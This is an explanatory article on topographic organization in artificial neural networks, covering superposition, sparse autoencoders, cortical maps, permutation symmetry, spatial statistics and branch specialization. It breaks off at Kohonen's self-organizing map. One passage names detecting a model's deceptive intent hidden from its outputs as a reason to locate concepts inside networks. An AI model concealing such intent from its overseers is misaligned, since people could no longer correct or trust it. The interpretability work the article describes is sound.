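# Topographic organization of units and features in neural networks

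## Units, features and the meanings of "near"

Topographic organization is an arrangement in which neighbouring elements respond to similar things. It is common in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, where cells a fraction of a millimetre apart often respond most strongly to the same part of the visual field, edges of the same tilt or the same sort of object. An ordinary artificial neural network has no physical surface, so it is not obvious which of its parts count as neighbours. Some researchers assign the parts positions on an imaginary grid, some penalize long connections during training, and some look for neighbourhoods in the geometry of the numbers inside a trained network.

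### Units, layers and features

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each number in a layer's list comes from one unit. The unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and usually applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces a negative result with zero. The result is the unit's activation. For example, a unit with weights 0.5 and −1 and a constant of zero that receives the inputs 3 and 1 has an activation of 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 0.5. A layer is a set of units working in parallel, and its activation vector lists all their activations. A layer of three units might give (0.5, 0, 2.1). *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls the space of these vectors the activation space, which has one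 dimension per unit.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a dog's snout. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some units in image classifiers cleanly match a single feature, but that such units seem rare in large language models. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes one unit in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such units are called polysemantic. Because a unit can respond to several unrelated features, researchers often look for a feature in a direction in activation space, which is a fixed pattern across many units that grows or shrinks with the strength of the feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the causal condition that changing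 the activity along the direction should change the behaviour connected with the concept. A direction may fail to meet this condition even if an observer can use it to detect the concept "dog".

A layer can also represent more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

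Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example of superposition small enough to check by hand. Three colours are represented by arrows 120° apart in a plane, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). Pure red has a dot product of 1 with its own arrow and −1/2 with each of the others, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the colour is recovered exactly. This fails when all three colours are present. A dark red made of 1/3 red alone and a salmon made of 1 red, 2/3 green and 2/3 blue are both represented by the point (1/3, 0). Superposition therefore depends on few features being active at once.

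A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features that lie along the axes of two units. Rotating the pair by 45° makes each unit respond to both features, but the feature directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost.

In a real network, nobody knows the features in advance. Researchers usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activation vectors. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an encoder that turns an activation vector x into a longer list f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ is a function such as ReLU, and a decoder that computes the reconstruction W_dec f(x) + b_dec. The SAE is trained to reconstruct x accurately while keeping few entries of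 f(x) active. Each column of W_dec is called a decoder direction and is a candidate feature. An SAE with three entries, trained on the colour vectors above, would ideally recover the three arrows. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) split a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features.

Such features are estimates, and sometimes poor ones. An SAE can split one of the network's features across several entries. Shi and colleagues also point to the more troubling result that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

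### Maps in the cortex

The best-studied biological maps are in the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing where many cells respond most strongly to edges of a particular orientation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that cells along a vertical path through the cat's cortex preferred the same orientation. Optical imaging later showed that the preferred orientation changes smoothly along the surface. All the orientations meet at points called pinwheels, so a small circle around one of these points passes through every orientation. The pattern repeats about every 0.5 to 1 mm, according to *Neural field model to reconcile structure with function in primary visual cortex*. Monkeys, cats, ferrets and tree shrews have these maps. In mice and rats, cells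 with different preferences are intermixed in a "salt-and-pepper" arrangement, with only weak clustering over short distances.

Higher visual cortex has patches for whole categories. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* notes that almost everyone has a region on the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, that responds most strongly to faces, and a region near the parahippocampal gyrus that responds most strongly to places. Neuroscientists call them the fusiform face area and the parahippocampal place area.

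### The cost of wiring

One explanation for such maps is the wiring-economy hypothesis, which holds that cells that must communicate lie close together because shorter nerve fibres take up less room in the skull. This explains the maps only if cells with similar responses communicate more with each other than with other cells.

Chklovskii and Koulakov, in *Ocular dominance patterns in mammalian visual cortex*, worked this out for ocular dominance, the tendency of a cell in primary visual cortex to respond more to one eye. In some species the left-eye and right-eye cells form alternating stripes or patches, while in others they are intermixed. Suppose the cells occupy a square grid, half of them for each eye, and each must connect to two cells of its own eye and two of the other. Alternating single rows give every cell the neighbours it needs, for a total wire length of 4 per cell. In stripes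 two rows wide, one connection must go to a diagonal neighbour, which raises the length to 3 + √2, or about 4.41. If each cell instead needs three connections with its own eye and one with the other, the wide stripes need a length of 4 and a mixed layout about 4.41, so segregation uses less wire.

With realistic numbers of connections, intermixing requires the least wiring only when the two connection counts differ by less than about 1%. Beyond that, stripes require the least if the eyes have roughly equal shares of the cells, and patches do once one eye's share falls below about 40%. Chklovskii and Koulakov drew the 40% contour on a published macaque map, and on visual inspection it followed the boundary between stripes and patches. This is a good sign for the theory, because the threshold hardly depends on the connection ratio and they did not fit it to the monkey data. But they found no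 measurements of the ratio, which determines whether the theory predicts intermixing or segregation into stripes or patches.

The hypothesis is an incomplete account of the whole brain. *The Wiring Economy Principle* reports that rearranging randomly placed regions of the human brain to minimize the wiring between them, given their known connections, produces a brain-like layout, but the reverse calculation, from layout to connections, does not recover the real network. *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* notes that wire length is not strictly minimal in the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose wiring biologists have mapped in full. *Coverage, continuity, and visual cortical architecture* finds that complete minimization produces plain stripes or crystal-like grids of pinwheels, and that realistic orientation maps appear when the minimization stops early.

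### Four senses of "near"

In the cortex, distance is a matter of millimetres. In an artificial network "near" can mean at least four things.

Two units can have adjacent indices, as units 17 and 18 of a layer do, but this reflects only their order in computer memory. Swapping two hidden units together with all their weights leaves the network's function unchanged (permutation symmetry). The order of the dictionary columns in an SAE is also arbitrary (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

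A researcher can also assign each unit a fixed position on a two-dimensional grid, called the sheet, and measure distance there. The position affects the network only if training uses it. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), the training objective compares the correlation between two units' responses with 1/(d + 1), where d is their distance on the sheet. This value is 0.5 at distance 1 and 0.1 at distance 9, so training pushes closer pairs towards more similar responses. Networks trained this way develop their own smooth maps and category patches.

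Two units can also be near by connection, meaning that the weight between them is strong or the wire between them is short. Strength depends only on the weights, but wire length is defined only if the units have positions. An early method by Jacobs and Jordan (1992), described in *Beyond topography* (2025), combined the two by penalizing each weight in proportion to the distance it spans. Units in the same layer of a plain feedforward network have no direct connections, so this sense of "near" applies between layers or where a layer feeds back into itself.

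Finally, two features can be near because their directions in activation space form a small angle. In a high-dimensional space, two random directions are usually almost perpendicular, so a small angle is unlikely to occur by chance.

These senses can conflict even in a layer with three units and three features. Suppose the feature for cats has the direction (1, 0, 0), dogs (0.6, 0.8, 0) and trains (0, 0, 1), so that cats load most heavily on unit 1, dogs on unit 2 and trains on unit 3. Units 1, 2 and 3 sit on the sheet at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 1), respectively. Recurrent connections have a weight of 0.9 between units 2 and 3 and 0.1 between the other pairs.

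| Sense of "near" | Cats and dogs (units 1 and 2) | Cats and trains (units 1 and 3) | Dogs and trains (units 2 and 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in index | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Distance on the sheet | 4 | 1 | 4.1 |
| Connection weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Angle between directions | 53° | 90° | 90° |

Cats are nearest to dogs by angle but nearest to trains by position on the sheet. The strongest connection is between dogs and trains, and cats and trains are farthest apart by index.

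Angles between features can depend on the choice of coordinates, although they may look like the most objective of the four because renumbering the units doesn't change them. Elhage and colleagues point out that where no function like ReLU singles out the unit axes, as in the word vectors at the entrance of a language model, one can apply any invertible linear transformation and undo it in the next weights. The result is the same model in different coordinates, but the angles can change if the transformation stretches the space rather than only rotating it.

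### Order, modules and single-concept units

Topography is easily confused with modularity and monosemanticity. A layer is topographic if units close together on the sheet respond to similar inputs. A network is modular if its units form groups that connect mainly within themselves, regardless of where the units are located. A unit is monosemantic if it responds to a single recognizable concept.

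A network can be topographic, modular or monosemantic without being either of the others. If units form a ring, with each connected to its two neighbours and preferring an edge tilted slightly further than the last, the network is topographic but has no modules, because there is no natural place to divide the ring. If each unit also has a second, unrelated preference that shifts gradually around the ring, such as for the pitch of a sound, the units are no longer monosemantic but the network is still topographic. A network is only modular if it has two tightly connected groups of polysemantic units whose members are scattered at random over the sheet. Units that each represent one concept, are all connected to one another and are placed at random form a network that is only monosemantic.

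The rodent visual cortex comes close to having connection groups without topography. Zhao and colleagues report that its excitatory cells connect preferentially to cells with similar preferences, although no large-scale map exists. This fits poorly with the wiring argument, since in Chklovskii and Koulakov's model even a slight preference for connecting to cells of the same kind means that segregation reduces the wiring needed. However, that result concerns ocular dominance and may not carry over to orientation. The review also discusses rival theories in which maps depend on how densely the cortex samples the input from the retina.

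There is more direct evidence for topography without monosemantic units. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained image classifiers with a penalty on weight differences between adjacent units of the sheet. Under the strongest penalty, the 16 units most active for a given class lay 6.1% closer together than in ordinary networks. The units' average selectivity was almost the same with the penalty (0.236) as without it (0.234), on a scale where 1 means responding to only one class. The topographic order was mild by the distance measure, so a more strongly ordered network might behave differently.

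The human face area provides similar evidence. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* (van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs, 2026) used brain scans of four people and found eight consistent dimensions of response there, including animals, food and text. Even the most face-selective voxels, the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures, responded to bodies and animals. But each voxel combines the activity of many cells, so individual cells could be more selective than the voxel as a whole.

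### What a known location would give an inspector

This matters to anyone who wants to inspect or change a network. Barez and colleagues list tasks for which watching the outputs is not enough, such as finding a deceptive intent that does not show in the outputs, or verifying that a capability is absent when behavioural tests can only confirm that one is present. These tasks require knowing where in the network to look. Suppose a concept depends on 16 units in a layer of 4,096. There are about 3 × 10⁴⁴ sets of that size. If the layer lies on a 64 × 64 sheet and the inspector knows that the 16 units form a 4 × 4 square, only 3,721 candidates remain. There are better methods than checking every set in the larger space, but the comparison gives an idea of how much a reliable map could narrow the search.

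A location would also suggest which units to delete, but topography alone is not enough to guide the deletion. Deleting the units in the square damages other concepts too if those units are polysemantic, and the computation may survive if the square is not a module, since part of the computation may run elsewhere. Barez and colleagues warn that even correctly identifying a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour, partly because other components of a network can compensate for one that a researcher has disabled (the "hydra effect").

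## Whether unit order means anything after ordinary training

In a plain hidden layer, units 16 and 18 are no more likely to be related to unit 17 than any other units are. Ordinary training makes every order of the units equally probable, because the network and the training procedure are both symmetric under reordering of the units.

### Reordering a hidden layer

Consider a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂ η(W₁x + b), where η applies a function such as ReLU to each entry separately. Row i of W₁ holds the incoming weights of unit i, and column i of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of any vector it multiplies. Reordering the rows of W₁, the entries of b and the columns of W₂ in the same way gives PW₁, Pb and W₂Pᵀ. Since η treats every entry alike, η(Pz) = Pη(z), and the new network computes

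W₂Pᵀ η(PW₁x + Pb) = W₂PᵀP η(W₁x + b) = W₂ η(W₁x + b).

The last step holds because PᵀP is the identity matrix. The output is therefore the same for every input.

Suppose a layer has two ReLU units with incoming weights (0.5, −1) and (1, 1), outgoing weights 2 and −3, and no biases. For the input (3, 1), the activations are 0.5 and 4, and the output is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 4 = −11. Swapping the two units changes the order of the activations to 4 and 0.5 and of the outgoing weights to −3 and 2, but the output is still −11. Swapping only the incoming weights changes the output to 2 × 4 − 3 × 0.5 = 6.5, so each unit's incoming and outgoing weights must move together to keep the output the same.

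*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) gives the rule for reordering hidden units, along with their weights, in a network of any depth without changing its function. Each hidden layer can have its own permutation, but the order of the inputs and outputs stays fixed because each one represents something specific, such as a pixel or a class score. A single hidden layer of 512 units can be ordered in about 10¹¹⁶⁶ ways, all of which give the same function.

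### Why training does not favour an order

Permutation symmetry alone does not show that unit order is meaningless, because a training procedure could finish by sorting the units from most to least selective without changing the network's function. Ruling out such a tendency also requires looking at how the weights are initialized and how they change. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that common initializations are invariant under reordering and that gradient-based training is equivariant, which means that reordering the units before training reorders the trained units in the same way.

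Both properties are easy to check for gradient descent. Write θ for the network's weights and Pθ for the same weights with the hidden units reordered. If the initial weights are independent draws from one distribution, Pθ is exactly as probable a starting point as θ. The loss L has the same value at both points, so the gradient at Pθ is the reordered gradient at θ. With a learning rate of ε, one training step from Pθ therefore gives

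Pθ − ε∇L(Pθ) = P(θ − ε∇L(θ)).

The same holds for every later step on the same data, so all orders start out equally probable and remain so at the end of training.

Most large networks train with Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. The argument still applies because Adam uses the same rule for every weight. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) states a slightly stronger property, that Adam is equivariant under signed permutations, which may flip the signs of coordinates as well as reorder them.

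Units 17 and 18 are therefore as likely to respond alike as units 17 and 400. Units in a layer may well resemble one another on average, but the expected similarity is the same for every pair of indices. A particular network can still contain a run of similar neighbours by chance, as a shuffled deck can contain three hearts in a row.

The symmetry argument fails if training uses the index. Training with a spatial loss does this deliberately, as does the training of some SAEs, which gives earlier entries priority. Small numerical effects, such as the order in which a processor adds numbers, could also break the symmetry slightly, but there is no obvious reason they would make neighbouring units alike.

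### Moran's I and the smoothness score

To test a real layer for spatial order, researchers need a number that rises when neighbours are similar. Moran's I is the usual choice. For N units with values x₁ to x_N and mean x̄, it is

I = (N / W) × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)².

Here wᵢⱼ is 1 if units i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all wᵢⱼ. The value x could be a unit's selectivity for faces.

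Four units in a row with selectivities 1, 1, −1 and −1 have a Moran's I of 1/3. Their mean is 0 and their squares add up to 4. The three neighbouring pairs, each counted in both directions, give a total weight W of 6. The products of neighbouring values are 1, −1 and 1, which add up to 1, or 2 when counted in both directions, so Moran's I is (4/6) × (2/4) = 1/3. Reordering the units along with their weights can change this statistic, but the network still computes the same function.

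| Order of the selectivities | Moran's I | Correlation of similarity with distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1/3 | −0.63 |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | −1/3 | 0.32 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 | 0.32 |

The other three arrangements are these with all the signs reversed, and they have the same scores. The average of Moran's I over all orders is therefore (1/3 − 1/3 − 1)/3 = −1/3. For N units the average is −1/(N − 1), whatever the values and whichever pairs count as neighbours. It is negative because deviations from the mean add up to zero, so if one unit is above the mean, the other units are, on average, below it. In a layer of 4,096 units the average is about −0.0002, so a value near zero indicates no spatial order.

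Because all orders are equally likely, shuffling can also be used to test significance. One shuffles the values across the positions many times and recomputes I each time. If c of the B shuffles score at least as high as the real layer, the p-value is (1 + c)/(B + 1). Four units are too few for this test, since two of the six arrangements reach the maximum of 1/3. With eight units, half at 1 and half at −1, only 2 of 70 arrangements are perfectly sorted, so the probability of a sorted row by chance is about 3%.

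Researchers must fix the units' positions before looking at their responses. Otherwise, they could get a high clustering score for any network by sorting its units by selectivity. Researchers have used Moran's I, a measure of spatial clustering, to compare TopoLM, a language model trained with a spatial loss, with a control model trained without one.

Moran's I as defined here uses one value per unit and compares only neighbours. A smoothness score uses every pair of units. It is the correlation between the similarity of two units' activations and their distance on the sheet, with the sign reversed so that layers where similarity falls more smoothly with distance score higher. The last column of the table shows the correlation before the sign is reversed, with a similarity of 1 for equal selectivities and −1 for opposite ones. This correlation is the same for the second and third orders,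 although their Moran's I values differ clearly.

This correlation averages zero over all orders. A permutation test for it should shuffle the units' positions and then recompute the distances. Shuffling the pairs separately would treat them as independent, but the six pairs in the example come from only four units.

### Where the architecture gives the index a meaning

In a convolutional layer, small filters slide across an image, and each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations with one entry for each place in the image. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* that the channels have no inherent order, but that permuting a filter's spatial axes changes the function. Adjacent places in a channel respond to adjacent patches of the image, so the layer has a map of the visual field by construction, much like the one in early visual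 cortex. It has no map of features, so channel 17 may detect curves while channel 18 detects fur.

In a transformer, the architecture of most large language models, the order of units in an attention layer is meaningful at the level of blocks, because several attention heads work in parallel and each has its own contiguous block of units. Each head computes a query vector for the current token (a word or piece of a word) and a key vector for each token it can attend to. The dot product of the query and a token's key determines how much the head takes from that token's value vector.

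Knyazev, Moudgil and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks*, give an example with six units and two attention heads. The first head's score is q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + q₃k₃, which stays the same if the queries and keys of units 1 to 3 are reordered together. Swapping units 3 and 4 moves q₄k₄ into the sum, so the score can change. The values can be in a different order from the queries and keys, as long as the output weights are reordered to match. Whole heads can also be swapped, so 2 × 3! × 3! = 72 of the 720 possible orders of the six value units preserve the function. Units 2 and 3 share a head, unlike units 3 and 4, but the order of the heads and the order of the values within each head are arbitrary.

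Many language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which gives the units of a query or key a real order. RoPE groups the coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) shows that the attention score then depends on the distance between two tokens rather than their absolute positions. Pair i rotates by base^(−2i/d) radians per token, where d is the number of coordinates in the head. With d = 128 and a base of 10,000, pair 0 completes a full turn about every 6 tokens, and pair 63 about every 54,000.

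Even with RoPE, the distance between two coordinates' indices can be misleading. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) describes a common convention that pairs coordinate j with coordinate j + d/2. When d = 128, coordinates 63 and 64 are adjacent in memory, but 63 belongs to the slowest-rotating pair and 64 to the fastest. Studying the order therefore requires converting indices to frequencies first.

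Trained heads use these frequencies differently. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) found distinct bands of low frequencies in heads that attend to a token's meaning, which makes sense because slow rotations change little with distance. The frequencies form an ordered axis inside a language model, but designers imposed this order, and it applies only to queries and keys.

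### Branch specialization

Architects can also split a layer into groups that cannot exchange information until a later layer. The best-known case is the image classifier AlexNet, whose designers divided the first two layers into halves to train it on two graphics processors. Voss and colleagues (2021) report in *Branch Specialization* that one half of the first layer developed black-and-white edge detectors and the other developed detectors for coarse patches of colour. The same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, split the early layers of other architectures or use a different set of natural images. A unit's index therefore gives some information about its function, but only by showing which half the unit belongs to. If the halves have the same design, chance determines which one develops the colour detectors.

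The clearest numerical evidence comes from InceptionV1, another image classifier, whose layers have four branches of unequal size. In layer mixed3a, a branch with 32 of the 256 units contains all nine units that distinguish black-and-white from coloured regions. In mixed3b, a branch with 96 of the 480 units contains all 30 curve-related units. If each function were equally likely to appear in any unit, the probabilities of these groupings would be below 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻²⁰ respectively. The researchers probably chose these categories after looking at the branches, so the probabilities overstate the evidence somewhat, but no plausible correction would make chance a reasonable explanation for the second grouping.

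These branches also use larger filters than the others, which is a confounding factor. Voss and colleagues reply that the corresponding branch of mixed3a has the same filter size but no curve units, although the two layers are adjacent and contain similar features. Filter size alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. The evidence is much less clear in the later layers of AlexNet, which appear to contain dozens of small clusters that are hard to distinguish from patterns in noise. Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* reports further examples of branch specialization in the later layers of InceptionV1, where polysemantic units had made it difficult to study directly.

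Voss and colleagues suggest that features sort by branch because of a feedback loop. In their account, the second layer of a branch can use only what the first layer of that branch supplies, so related features benefit from being together. They also analysed the absolute weights between the first two convolutional layers in networks without branches. The main pattern of variation separated units for colour from units for black and white, which means that each kind connects mostly to different units in the next layer. A layer without branches thus seems to contain the same groups as a branched one, but with each group's units scattered across the indices.

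### The residual stream

The residual stream of a transformer is a vector that runs through the whole model. Each layer reads from it and adds its result back. As with a language model's input word vectors, no function like ReLU acts on its coordinates, so apart from normalization, one can rotate it and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's output. It therefore has much more symmetry than a hidden layer, and in theory its individual coordinates should have no significance.

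In practice, features in a transformer's residual stream do align with individual coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. A feature with a random direction would spread over all the coordinates. To measure the effect without choosing a threshold for extreme values, they used kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher for one with heavy tails. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

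Elhage and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- **Normalization.** The standard version treats the coordinates slightly differently from other directions. They replaced it with a version that is unaffected by rotation, but the heavy tails remained.
- **Numerical precision.** Rotating a trained model hardly changed its loss. Models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers also performed as well as the original.
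- **The optimizer.** Adam scales each coordinate's step separately, so it can favour the coordinate axes over other directions. This was the strongest remaining suspect, but they did not test it directly.

A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, ran that test on a language model with 12 million parameters. The model's special axes disappeared when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam. In a controlled comparison on a matrix-fitting problem, *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* found that a general rotation of the coordinates changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size but left gradient descent's unchanged up to rounding error. Together these results are good evidence that Adam causes the special axes, although the direct test on a language model used a very small one.

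Adam's update rule distinguishes the coordinate axes from other directions, but it does not give their order any meaning. It treats coordinates 700 and 701 the same way, so chance determines which coordinates become extreme, and the neighbours of an extreme coordinate are no more likely than other coordinates to become extreme. The index does identify the same channel of communication across layers, because any reordering must be the same at every layer. Coordinate 700 in an early layer is therefore the same channel as coordinate 700 in a late one.

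### What survives reordering

A network can have plenty of structure even if the order of its units means nothing. Reordering the units doesn't change any quantity that treats them as a set. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, give the example of the representational similarity matrix, which holds the dot products between the activation vectors for different inputs. Each dot product is a sum with one term per unit, so the order of the units doesn't affect it.

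However, a quantity that stays the same when units are reordered can still differ between networks that compute the same function. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged but quadruples the unit's contribution to the similarity matrix. Theiss and colleagues found networks with identical functions whose similarity matrices were nearly uncorrelated.

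#### The pairing of input and output weights

An index also links a unit's incoming weights to its outgoing weights. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) studied this link in transformer MLP blocks, whose hidden units read from the residual stream and write back to it. In their terms, a unit's reader is the direction it responds to, and its writer is the direction it adds to the stream. Reordering readers and writers together does not change what the block computes. If only the writers are reordered, the block keeps the same readers and writers but pairs them differently.

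Suppose two units have readers (1, 0) and (0, 1) and writers (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each writer points opposite to its reader, so the dot products of the pairs sum to −2. If the units swap writers, the sum becomes 0, even though the set of readers and the set of writers are unchanged.

Oh and colleagues trained models with 29, 124 and 405 million parameters, three of each size, and compared the real pairing of readers and writers with 999 random re-pairings. For each pairing, they measured the symmetry of the block's Jacobian, the matrix that gives each output coordinate's sensitivity to each input coordinate. In every trained model, the real pairing scored higher than all the re-pairings, while in untrained models it fell within the random range. Training therefore creates a relation between readers and writers beyond their shared storage location.

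In most units, the writer and reader point in opposing directions. In the largest of these models, the writer pointed more than 90° away from the reader in 83.2% of units, compared with half at initialization. The share was 98.5% among the 16 most strongly coupled units of each block. Such a unit tends to reduce the signal that activated it. Oh and colleagues leave open why training produces this arrangement. The structure of language may be part of the reason, because the strong opposition did not form when they trained on text with the tokens in random order.

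They also permuted the writers partway through training, then continued training. The writers moved part of the way back towards those that their readers were paired with in an undisturbed run, while the readers hardly changed. After the three earlier interventions, the loss returned to normal even though the regrown writers had a cosine of only about one half with the originals. A different pairing can therefore work equally well, so the partial recovery does not show that the network needs one particular assignment.

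The pairing has limited relevance to topography because it links row 17 of one matrix to column 17 of the next, but doesn't link unit 17 to unit 18. Oh and colleagues did find relations between different units. In the middle layers, only about a third of the Jacobian's excess symmetry came from units' own row-column pairs, and the rest came from units that each read the direction the other writes. These relations depend on directions in the residual stream, so they too are unrelated to how close the units' indices are.

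#### Clusters in the connection graph

Groups of strongly connected units also stay the same when the units are reordered. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated a network as a graph and weighted each connection by the absolute value of its weight in the network. They divided the units into 12 groups and used the normalized cut, or n-cut, to measure how well separated the groups were. Each group has a fraction: the total weight of the connections leaving the group, divided by the total weight of all connections at its units, with internal connections counted twice. The n-cut is the sum of these fractions, so a low value indicates well-separated groups.

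For example, let units A and B in one layer connect to units C and D in the next. The weights are 0.9 for A–C and B–D, and 0.1 for A–D and B–C. Dividing the units into {A, C} and {B, D} gives 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2. Dividing them into {A, D} and {B, C} gives 1.8. Renumbering the units changes neither value.

This also means that a test cannot shuffle the units, as it would for Moran's I. Filan and colleagues shuffled the individual weights within each layer instead, which keeps their distribution but destroys their arrangement. The outcome depended on how the networks were trained:

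| Networks | More clusterable than shuffled versions? |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, small images | Typically, when trained with dropout |
| Small convolutional | Before pruning, with a penalty on squared weights; pruning did not help |
| VGG on the CIFAR-10 images | Usually not, except with dropout and pruning |
| Six large ImageNet classifiers | Yes, reliably |

Dropout silences random units during training, and pruning removes weak connections. The ImageNet result is the most relevant to networks in actual use, because other researchers had trained those models for accuracy, not clusterability. Filan and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of images. Networks that had to add two independent digits were more clusterable, relative to shuffled versions of themselves, than networks that saw two images of the same digit. This fits the idea that clusters form when parts of a task can be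 done separately.

The measure uses only weights, however, so a cluster may not correspond to a recognizable function. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) started from function instead. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, they ran ten million prompts through the language model Llama-3.1-8B and estimated which MLP units most influenced each prediction. They linked units that were influential together more often than expected from their individual frequencies, then searched the resulting graph for tightly linked communities.

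One community consists of six units, each in a different layer, with indices such as 5,664, 3,846 and 13,390. It promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". Shilov and colleagues measured its effect with the KL divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical. Removing the six units changed the prediction greatly, with a median divergence of 4.99. They then instead kept these six, plus four units that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts, and removed the other 86,000 or so MLP units in the six layers. This gave a median divergence of only 0.053.

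Because it includes a causal test, this result is stronger evidence than a low n-cut that the units work as a group. But the communities explain only part of what the model does. For 10.3% of new prompts, a community accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, and for 3.3% it did so for at least twelve layers. The remaining prompts may involve computations spread over many units, or communities that the method missed. In either case, an inspector has to build the graph to find the groups, because their members are not located together.

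### Making units identifiable

Arbitrary order causes a practical problem when researchers compare or combine networks. If unit 17 detects curves in one training run and fur in another, averaging the two networks' weights blends unrelated units and usually ruins the combined network. Researchers usually address this by searching for a permutation that matches the units before averaging. Ito and colleagues instead search for a permutation that keeps the two networks' computations from interfering with each other. They used this method to combine a classifier of handwritten digits and a classifier of clothing into a single network.

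Another approach breaks the symmetry before training, so that each index has the same role in every run. Bürgin and colleagues call such units identifiable. They study layers whose weights have the form F + D ⊙ W, where W is trainable, F and D are fixed, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. D can block some connections, while F adds random weights. Since every unit has its own fixed part, swapping two units' trainable weights generally changes the function.

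A small example adapted from Bürgin and colleagues shows that this formal asymmetry may have little effect. The data contain two signals, a and b, and the four inputs are a, εa, b and εb. Unit 1 receives only the first and last inputs, and unit 2 only the middle two. If ε is 0.1, unit 1 can read a with a weight of 1 but needs a weight of 10 for b, and the reverse is true for unit 2. Training tends to favor small weights, so unit 1 will tend to read a and unit 2 will tend to read b. If ε is 1, both units can read either signal with a weight of 1, so they are interchangeable in practice despite their different connections.

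The experiments support this account. Bürgin and colleagues trained pairs of networks on handwritten digits and averaged their weights without matching the units first. With blocked connections alone, the averaged networks still performed badly. When they added large fixed weights, averaging without matching worked nearly as well as using the best permutation they could find. The benefit depended on the data. In a synthetic task, averaging reduced training accuracy by 46.4 percentage points when the data varied in two dimensions, but by 6.1 points when they varied in 32.

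The large fixed weights that make units identifiable also restrict what each unit can learn, and Bürgin and colleagues prove that in the extreme case a network with one hidden layer cannot approximate certain functions well. They also do not produce a topographic order. The fixed weights in these methods are independent random numbers, so the fixed part of unit 17 is no more similar to that of unit 18 than to that of unit 400. Even if a feature appeared at the same index in every run, the neighbouring units would give no information about it. For neighbouring units to become alike, the training or the architecture has to relate them by position.

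## Self-organizing maps and other methods that learn a layout from data

Teuvo Kohonen introduced the self-organizing map in the 1980s. Its learning rule relates units by their position on a sheet, so that when one unit learns from an input, the units around it also learn from that input, but to a lesser degree. Kohonen (2013), in *Essentials of the self-organizing map*, describes it as a data analysis method related to vector quantization, which summarizes many data points by a few typical ones.

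### Kohonen's algorithm

Each unit has a fixed position on the sheet and a prototype, which is a vector with as many entries as the input. Training repeats four steps:

1. Present an input x.
2. Find the winner c, the unit whose prototype has the smallest Euclidean distance from x.
3. Move the prototypes of the winner and its neighbours on the sheet towards x.
4. Reduce the learning rate and the width of the neighbourhood slightly, then take the next input.

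The update for the prototype mᵢ of unit i is

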